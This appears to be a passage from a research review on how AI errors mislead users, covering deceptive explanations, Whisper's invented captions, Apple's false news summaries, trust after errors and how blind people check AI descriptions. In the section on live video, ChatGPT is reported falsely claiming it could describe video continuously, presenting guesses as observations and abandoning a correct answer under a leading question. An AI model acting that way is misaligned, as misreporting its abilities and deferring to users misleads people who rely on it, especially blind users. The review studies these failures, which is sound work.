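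In *A Classroom Study of LLM-generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) studied feedback on incorrect programs in a course with 215 students. Some students received written hints, and others received an AI-generated test case, an example that the program supposedly fails. The hints were associated with higher completion rates and faster progress to a correct program. The effects of the test cases varied and depended heavily on whether the cases were valid. An invalid test case could easily lead a student to look for a fault that isn't there.

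### How explanations make false claims more convincing

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 1,192 Americans to separate the effect of a false explanation from that of a wrong verdict. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. On average, half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation.

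Danry and colleagues generated the explanations by prompting GPT-3 to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The false explanation made the story sound researched by adding details such as a nationwide bus tour that would stop in several cities, including Raleigh.

A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, making the label's effect a little over 40% larger in both cases.

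When a false explanation supported a false headline, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed the headline slightly more than others did. Higher scores on a test of reflective thinking didn't protect people from false explanations either. Readers did not accept everything they read, because they found explanations for false headlines less convincing when the logic was faulty, but an explanation can be logical and still start from an invented fact.

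The results for headlines are more reliable than those for trivia. One trivia example printed in the paper treats it as true that an aeroplane's black box is black, and labels as "deceptive" an explanation that correctly says it is bright orange. Danry and colleagues also selected the explanations for quality, so an unfiltered model might have been less persuasive in 2024, though current models write far better than GPT-3. They measured belief in single claims rather than broader comprehension, and someone can wrongly believe a headline without misunderstanding anything else.

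Explanations can also make people accept more of an AI's answers in general. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found this effect with science and mathematics problems that participants mostly couldn't solve themselves.

### Invented sentences in captions

People reading live captions may take an invented sentence for the speaker's own words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) is the best-known study of such inventions and the source of the 1% estimate for Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises its other findings. Koenecke and colleagues transcribed more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, which makes it hard to produce or understand language. They judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or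 made false associations. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia, so the people whose speech is hardest to follow are also more likely to have invented words attributed to them.

Whisper is still widely used and still invents text. In Zolkepli's tests, the large-v3 version produced words for 26 of 42 silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips with other non-speech sounds. Meetings are mostly speech, so rates in real recordings are much lower. Zolkepli also searched several collections for two signs of invented text: six or more repetitions in a row, and words where a separate program detected no speech.

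| Type of recording | Clips with signs of invented text |
|---|---|
| YouTube audio with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| Podcasts and YouTube audio, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Conference calls | 0.39% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |

These figures probably miss the most deceptive inventions. Zolkepli's search covers repetitive text and text in silent stretches, so it would not find a sensible sentence that Whisper adds in the middle of real speech.

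*Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that inventions within speech are recognisable in most cases and that reviewers can filter them out. This may be true of a reviewer who has the recording and time to replay it, but a deaf person reading live captions can't check them that way. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations, and some were much easier to spot than others. In one conversation, a woman was talking about her mother's death when the transcript switched to "My wife, whom I loved so much", which a careful reader might well suspect was a mistake. In another, the transcript contained "That really strained me" followed by "That really upset me", and nothing in the text shows which of the two was invented.

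Training a speech recogniser to stay silent when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included audio without speech. It produced words for 17% of silent clips but recovered only 41% of phrases that people had actually spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained a version on both non-speech audio and recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. This version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still produced words for 48% of real recordings without voices.

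All these studies counted or described the fabrications but did not test readers' comprehension. It is unknown how often people believe an invented caption or how long the false belief lasts.

### Apple's false news summaries

In late 2024, Apple introduced an AI feature that shortened notifications, including news alerts, so that people could read them at a glance. The feature had a very large audience, and *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) describes several of its errors. One summary falsely attributed to the BBC a report that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Another reported that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final that had not yet taken place. A third attributed to the *New York Times* a report that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested.

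An editor at ProPublica pointed out a false summary in November 2024, but Apple didn't suspend its news summaries until January 2025. It later restored them with a warning in red text, which was still there in August 2026. By then Apple was reportedly offering publishers multiyear deals to supply Siri with current news.

The inventions in these summaries were easy to accept because the text was short and fluent, which gave readers no cause to doubt it, and because it carried the name of a news organisation they already trusted. Readers could have caught the errors by opening the full alert, but a summary is meant to save people from reading the original, and someone who thinks they know the news has little reason to open the story. Pearl gives no figures on how many people believed the false reports, so the case shows that such errors reached the public but not how much they affected understanding.

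### What carries over from tutoring to live tools

The finding about beginners probably carries over to live settings, and may matter even more there. When a filter like ParseJargon's removes the terms a listener knows, every false definition that remains reaches someone poorly equipped to recognise the error. The product manager who reads that "pre-training" means cleaning data is in the same position as Li and colleagues' statistics beginners, except that she has only a few seconds to read the card and no practice problem to test the definition against.

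The benefit that Steinbach and colleagues found is much less likely to carry over to listeners. Their learners had a problem in front of them, could compare the feedback with their own attempt, and took extra time when something seemed wrong. A listener has usually not tried to define the term herself, so she has nothing to compare the card with. If she stops to think about it, she misses what the speaker says next.

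A short explanation could help or hurt a user's understanding. Li and colleagues (2026) found that learners were better at detecting a chatbot's logical errors when its answers were shorter. Cards in live tools are already very short, which may help when a definition contradicts itself, but most one-sentence definitions contain no reasoning to check. They also leave less room for correct information, whereas a long worked solution with one mistake can still teach the method.

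Live tools have one advantage over a tutor, in that the speaker keeps providing information. If the researcher in the meeting mentions that pre-training took three weeks on 500 chips, the product manager may suspect that the card is wrong, or she may conclude that cleaning data takes a surprising amount of computing power. None of the experiments discussed here shows which is more common.

The size of the effect Li and colleagues found doesn't apply to a talk either. They measured scores on problems related to the errors, but most of a talk doesn't depend on any one card. If 3 of 60 cards are false, a general quiz may not cover any of them, and the average score will hardly change even if every listener believes all three. To measure the harm, researchers would need to ask specifically about the falsely defined terms, preferably after the cards have disappeared.

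## How do errors change users' confidence in the tool and in themselves?

People become less willing to use a tool after they see it fail. An error they don't notice doesn't lower their trust, and it can leave them surer of a wrong answer than they would have been of their own guess. The experiments used diagrams, forecasts, quizzes and reading tasks instead of live captions or explanations. Participants usually had more time than a listener does, and in several studies they learned immediately whether the AI was right.

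### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a prompt they wrote. A correct diagram earned them $0.50.

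The bidding followed the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which rewards people for bidding exactly what they think the tool is worth. For each task, the software drew a random price. A participant who bid at least that much paid the random price, not her bid, and used the tool. Otherwise she kept her money and did not use the tool.

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of getting a correct diagram. Using the tool is then worth 60% of $0.50, or $0.30, on average. If she bids $0.20 and the price is $0.25, she misses a bargain. If she bids $0.40 and the price is $0.35, she pays more than the tool is worth to her. So her best bid is $0.30, if she cares only about her average winnings.

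A survey answer costs nothing, but a bid commits people to a decision, which makes it a measure of reliance.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. These bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, although participants had watched the tool succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The bids fell much less than the tool's success rate did. They were probably low to begin with because some people dislike gambling and some doubted their own prompts, so a bid measures confidence in oneself as well as in the tool.

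Anthis and colleagues expected errors on the simplest diagrams to do more damage than errors on the most complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks is hard to predict. Bids averaged $0.23 after easy-task errors and $0.25 after hard-task errors, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents but could easily have missed a gap of one or two cents. On a questionnaire, however, easy-task errors lowered participants' expectations of AI significantly more than hard-task errors did, so a survey alone would have led to a different conclusion.

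In these bids, people decide whether to use a tool before they see its output. The product manager in the meeting has already turned hers on and has to decide whether to believe each card. Nobody tells her which cards were wrong, whereas the participants in this experiment saw every failure and then a summary of the error rate.

### Abandoning a tool that does better than people

Older research found that people are less forgiving of mistakes made by software than of mistakes made by a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students had done, or how many air passengers each US state had. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The human was the participant in four of the five studies and someone else in the fifth.

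The model forecast more accurately than people every time, and on the passenger task human forecasts had nearly twice as much error. But participants who had seen the model's results, including its misses, chose it less often than those who hadn't. Participants who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

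In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people's confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 if they had never seen it forecast and 2.49 if they had. Seeing the errors in their own forecasts barely changed people's confidence in those forecasts. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

Unlike a forecaster, a listener who needs a definition has no answer of her own to fall back on. If she turns off the explanation cards, she has to search, interrupt or go without, and most of the professionals in Song and colleagues' diary study didn't look terms up or ask. So she may well keep using the tool after she has stopped trusting it.

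Feedback can also increase trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally grew as people watched an AI perform well, then dropped just after its advice made one of their answers worse. People also did worse on the task after such a drop. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the timing of an error matters as well as the overall error rate.

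### Recovery after confident errors

Trust takes longer to recover when the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). They showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then saw the result.

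For one group, the AI's stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right throughout. A second group saw ten questions like this, then five on which the AI was wrong but 70% to 100% confident, then 45 more like the first ten. The first group bet about 7 cents per question and the second about 5. The second group correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the first. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets by less.

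A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
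| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

In an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants bet on whether an AI was right. A single confident error by the AI had no significant effect on their bets. After five such errors, participants ended up judging the AI almost as well as the control group did, but they still bet less. The researchers treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, which is only partly right. Participants were betting on their own judgement and could have bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so the lower bets also show that they had become less sure of their ability to tell when it was right.

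Distrust also spread from one topic to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. A listener who catches one bad definition may therefore doubt the next card, even if it covers a topic on which the model is reliable. The game lasted about seven minutes, so it can't show whether distrust lasts until the next day's meeting.

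An explanation may help trust recover faster. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people, trust in a robot returned almost to its earlier level when the robot explained the behaviour that had reduced that trust. Trust ended at 7.89 with an explanation and 6.21 without one. A live tool can explain a mistake only if it has detected the mistake, and the models that write false definitions usually don't detect their errors.

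People differ widely in how they say hallucinations affect their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants reported that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of the last group had not known about hallucinations and probably lost trust when they saw an example in the survey. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of reactions to chatbots' apologies, about 18% of participants expressed distrust after a hallucination and 9% after another kind of factual error, while a fifth said their trust would depend on the chatbot's future performance.

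### Distrusting AI but believing the article

A user who distrusts AI can still be misled, because they may not check an answer, or may check it without finding the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review the evidence on whether distrust protects users of chatbots that speak on an organisation's behalf, such as an airline's service assistant. They distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance.

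All 18 studies in the table in Blanchard and colleagues' review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Few involve a real organisation's chatbot. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the reviewers found few tests of it.

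*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence in the review that distrust and resistance are separate. In two experiments with 1,223 Americans, most participants read a misleading article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The second experiment's version included invented experts and statistics, such as a professor who had supposedly shown that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%.

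Before the article, Spearing and colleagues had some participants read an "inoculation", a passage explaining that AI systems reproduce human biases and make things up. It lowered their trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but did not significantly reduce their agreement with the article's claims. Neither did ChatGPT's own one-line disclaimer, which the researchers tested in the first experiment.

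The second experiment added a "debunking" after the article, which told readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and listed criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced the article's influence on what readers thought of the claims but did not significantly lower their general trust in AI, whereas the other intervention changed what they thought of AI. Only readers who got both interventions ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

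The inoculation may have had some effect. In the first experiment the data favoured no effect on agreement, but in the second there was a small, non-significant reduction (p = 0.07), and debunking did not work significantly better than inoculation in a direct comparison. The outcome was also agreement with political opinions, which is a looser measure than belief in a false definition. Still, inoculation probably did so little because readers knew that the article might be wrong but didn't know enough economics to see where, and that explanation applies to definitions as well.

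A listener can know that AI makes mistakes and still not know that a card about "pre-training" is false. A debunking would help her, but someone has to know the card is false and tell her.

Some evidence points the other way. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people who generally trusted AI more followed faulty advice more often, while those who enjoy hard thinking, or are better at unfamiliar problems, rejected it more often. These are correlations, and people who already distrust AI may differ in other ways from people whom a warning has just made distrustful. Puzzles also contain everything a solver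 needs to check the answer, unlike a one-sentence definition.

### Answers that contradict each other

Contradictory answers can alert users to a specific problem, which a general warning can't do. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the United Kingdom (correct) or Germany (incorrect), and answered three comprehension questions.

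People who read passages that disagreed rated the AI's ability lower. Some decided it couldn't be trusted at all, while others thought its reasoning was sound even though its conclusions conflicted. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

Lee and colleagues also report that inconsistency improved comprehension, but the evidence for this is weaker. Average comprehension scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. The benefit appeared in a regression that adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. In this study, passages disagreed unless that share was 0% or 100%, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of the share correct.

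Their simulation, which resampled the data to imitate AIs of different accuracy, gives a better comparison. At every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, people shown two passages did slightly better than people shown one, and people shown three did slightly worse. Two passages may be enough to make readers think, while three give them more to read and let them go with the majority.

The passages' effect on people's initial answers was much larger. When all the passages agreed with each other but not with the participant, 54 of 57 participants adopted the AI's answer. Nineteen of those 57 had initially been right, and 18 of them switched to the wrong country. Some may only have been reporting what the passage stated, as in any reading test. When three passages disagreed, about 70% of participants whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to the majority's answer. That share was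 almost the same whether the majority was right (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16). Disagreement among the passages made people more likely to keep their own answer, but it doesn't seem to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

A live tool could generate two definitions and show both when they conflict. A listener would then have twice as much to read in the few seconds before the next card, and ParseJargon's users already felt overwhelmed when it defined every term.

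### Confidence when nobody notices the error

The findings so far concern errors that people noticed or had reason to suspect, but many errors go unnoticed. The statistics learners, for example, had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When users miss an error, they don't lose confidence in the tool, and they often become more confident in themselves.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, showed this by asking 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that rarely appear in text online and used a model that got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

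In the third of five experiments, people without AI answered correctly 28% of the time and declined to answer 17% of the time. With AI available, those figures fell to 10% and 1%. Average confidence in their answers was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among participants who won or lost $0.10 per answer, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. This incentive led people to ask the AI less often and answer more accurately, but it didn't significantly lower the confidence of those who had the AI.

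The final experiment is closest to a live tool, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. The share of questions that people declined fell from 35% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure confidence in that version, so the evidence that unrequested advice makes people feel surer is indirect. The questions were also a worst case, and newer models correctly answered most of those the researchers tried on them. The result therefore shows how people behave when the AI is wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often they will be misled.

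When a tool declines to explain a term such as "pre-training", a listener in a meeting knows that she doesn't understand it and can ask about it afterwards. If she reads a false card instead, she thinks she has no need to ask. ParseJargon's users may therefore have reported higher confidence partly because they had an answer to every question, whether or not they understood the talk better. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), seeing the AI's advice made people more confident in themselves and in the AI, regardless of how much they relied on it. Those who received advice also missed important pieces of information.

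Satisfaction is an equally poor guide. In a product-search experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people enjoyed searching with an AI more, even when their decisions were less accurate. Users of live lecture notes have likewise preferred fully automatic ones.

### After the tool is gone

Studies disagree about whether the confidence people gain from an AI lasts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (a different Li from the tutoring study) in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed. Their confidence stayed high after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect only partly. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics*, by contrast, the change in confidence did not carry over to later tasks that people did without advice. The results may differ because confidence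 carries over only when the next task resembles the last.

Improved performance doesn't necessarily last either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so the study tested the effects of good advice.

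Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on new items, which participants judged alone just afterwards, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, almost entirely because they got worse at spotting fakes.

The study gives good evidence that participants didn't learn to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that the chatbot made them worse at it. Their accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Accuracy at the end of sessions fell more sharply, and Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of that fall. The study also had no group that did the task for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could have contributed.

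People did better on their own when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and worse when it had given away the answer at the start (−0.31). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* takes this as a sign that slower, question-led tools are better for learning. Causation could also run the other way, because the chatbot adapted its replies to what each person had said. A tool that explains terms during a talk can hardly stop to ask questions, so it has to give the answer at once.

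Remembering a fact is different from learning a skill, and a listener mostly needs the fact. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in four countries that still had measurable effects on belief two weeks later, and COVID-19 fact-checks whose effects disappeared within weeks. A listener might remember a correct definition for about as long, without getting better at working out the next term. She could also remember a false one, especially if she feels sure of it and never looks it up.

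## How do people check AI output, and what helps them catch an error?

An edit button helps only if the user suspects an error. To correct the false definition of "pre-training", the product manager has to doubt it and then find out what the term means, but nothing on the card gives her a reason to doubt it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem when 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. Their average confidence in those wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer (5.97). Kim and colleagues then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, and had participants try the questions again. Participants kept their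 original answer in 44 of 47 cases.

People who do check usually compare the output with what they already know, go back to the source, try a second tool or ask someone.

### How blind people check AI descriptions

Blind people who use AI to describe photos get a lot of practice at checking its output, because they can't just look at the picture. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about apps such as Seeing AI, which reads text and describes scenes, and Be My AI, which used GPT-4 to answer questions about photos.

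Participants recognised many errors from what they already knew. One heard "Heetos" and assumed the packet contained Cheetos, and another was used to web addresses ending in "dot corn" instead of "dot com". A third tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it list brands that the bar didn't sell. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) gives a similar example of blind people recognising an error when a description puts an accordion in a kitchen.

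This kind of check fails when the error is plausible. Seeing AI gave one participant a deadline of October 1st for paperwork that was due on January 10th, and either date was believable. Prior knowledge can also make people doubt a correct description. One participant, who had worked in several schools and never come across a vending machine in a staff room, was suspicious when Be My AI described one, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

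Touch and hearing let blind people check some descriptions against the object itself. When an app described an item as possibly an ice pop, one participant felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. Another rejected the description of a shirt as "light blue" because the material felt like that of a lavender one. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which exploring images by touch made blind people more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. But people can't use touch to check ordinary print, such as the dose on a medicine label.

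Checking with a second app can reveal an error without revealing the correct answer. One participant photographed a room with two apps, and one identified an object as a clock while the other identified it as a hat. Another participant knew that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order, but couldn't check with Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of text. Two apps can also make the same mistake, especially if they use the same model.

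Asking the same tool again is quicker, but the wording of the question matters. In *ADCanvas* (2026), a study of blind people writing audio descriptions for videos, an AI agent told one participant that two cakes had been baked in a microwave. The draft description didn't mention a microwave, so he asked whether one appeared at that point in the video, a specific question that didn't suggest an answer. The agent said no, and the detail turned out to come from cooking instructions on the screen.

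A leading question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who held up two spray bottles, which ChatGPT correctly identified as ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, and ChatGPT switched to that answer. She then asked a neutral question, what the label said, but the wrong answer was already part of the conversation. ChatGPT repeated it, then apologised for having said grapefruit.

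Other people are often the best check. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Be My AI user who needed to set a thermostat and called a sighted volunteer by video. He read the setting as 69, asked what she wanted, and told her to keep turning until it reached 71. But a volunteer may not be free, and people may not want to show a stranger their medical or financial papers. Asking also reveals that the person can't see. One of Chang and colleagues' participants thought blind users might feel dismissed when an AI tells them to ask someone nearby.

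### How often experienced users miss errors

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these checks work in daily life. For two weeks, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that relied on GPT-4o to describe each photo in a sentence and answer follow-up questions. All of them had used similar apps before.

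Of the descriptions, 92% contained no false details, but the answers were much less accurate. Of 549 questions that the photo could answer, 122 (22.2%) got a reply containing false information. For questions about text and graphics the share was 34.6%, and the errors were often subtle, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries. The low ratings typically followed errors that users discovered immediately by acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. For example, the app told one participant that a cheese had no visible blue mould, but a friend nearby saw some. The comparison is rough, because a low rating isn't the same as noticing an error and one entry could contain several errors, but it suggests that many errors went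 unnoticed.

One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app kept being right. A listener could easily do the same with a tool that gets 57 of 60 cards right. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but users then have less reason to keep checking.

### Checking a live video description

Live video adds another problem, because users may not know whether silence means there is nothing to report. Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's live video mode, released in December 2024, with eight blind or low-vision people. One participant asked it to speak up when it could see the main label on a spice bottle. It agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way round without hearing anything. He guessed that it couldn't read the label, but this version spoke only in reply to a question.

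Most participants asked ChatGPT whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly told them that it could. One of them tested this by moving the camera and waiting. When nothing happened, he concluded that it was lying to him. Participants then resorted to repeating the same short question, and one asked 18 times whether ChatGPT could see an umbrella before it found one.

Even when participants asked a direct question, ChatGPT sometimes gave an answer that sounded like a description of the video but wasn't based on it. When one participant asked for the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, it listed what such products usually contain, then asked whether she could read the label herself. It told another participant that a lift was behind a wooden door, but when questioned, it replied that it had assumed this from typical building layouts.

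Some participants protected themselves by combining ChatGPT's directions with their own hearing and mobility skills. This is probably the most practical check for someone on the move, but it works only for things they can hear or feel. The study was small. Live video models have improved since then, but *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), which compares a voice agent with human helpers, still describes such agents as often unreliable in real-world tasks.

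When no explanation card appears for a term, a listener also cannot tell whether the tool missed the term, predicted that she already knows it, or is still processing it.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Designers can try to help users catch errors by adding cues to the output, such as explanations, links or warnings. A good cue makes people reject more wrong answers but not more right ones, so researchers have to measure the two effects separately.

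Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

| Average | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
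| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Minutes when Theta was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

People accepted the bare wrong answers more often than the bare right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The overall levels therefore don't apply to ordinary questions, but the differences between columns are still informative.

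Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The rise for right answers could be due to chance, but sources clearly affected right and wrong answers differently. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers about as often as when it gave neither, so the explanation seems to have cancelled out most of the benefit of the sources.

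Sources help mainly when people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click and about 20% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in general. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the sources were generally accurate.

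Participants who clicked a link spent about 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't. A listener can't spare an extra minute in the middle of a talk. ParseJargon's unfiltered version would have shown about two new definitions in that minute. A link on a card is therefore mostly useful after the meeting, if the card is still available. An explanation takes less time to read than a linked source, but it makes a false card more convincing.

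Contradictions within an explanation were a more useful cue. One of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them in Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the study can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject a right answer.

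Listeners can notice a contradiction without searching for more information, so it is one of the few cues they could use during a talk, at least when a card is long enough to contradict itself. But readers with no time limit failed to catch about 70% of Theta's contradictory answers.

### The full text, a few passages or an AI's explanation

Checking a claim against a source is easier if someone has already found the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 people who checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. For example, an answer might place a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw another AI's explanation.

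| Average | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct judgements overall | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

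The estimates in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The main result is that people who saw AI explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They still scored well because even someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%, and the three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. They were also just as confident as the others.

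People who saw the passages caught slightly more errors than those who saw the full article, but they also rejected more correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough evidence to confirm it.

The experiment was a harsh test of AI explanations. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its responses sometimes included objections. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was right or wrong. Participants therefore had good reason to expect an independent check, but when the answer was wrong, they often got an argument for it. An AI that did check for mistakes might have helped them more.

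People were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support when the answer was a simple fact, such as a location. When the answer was a list or summary, they were significantly less accurate with AI explanations than with the full article. A short definition may be closer to a simple fact, whereas AI meeting notes are closer to a summary.

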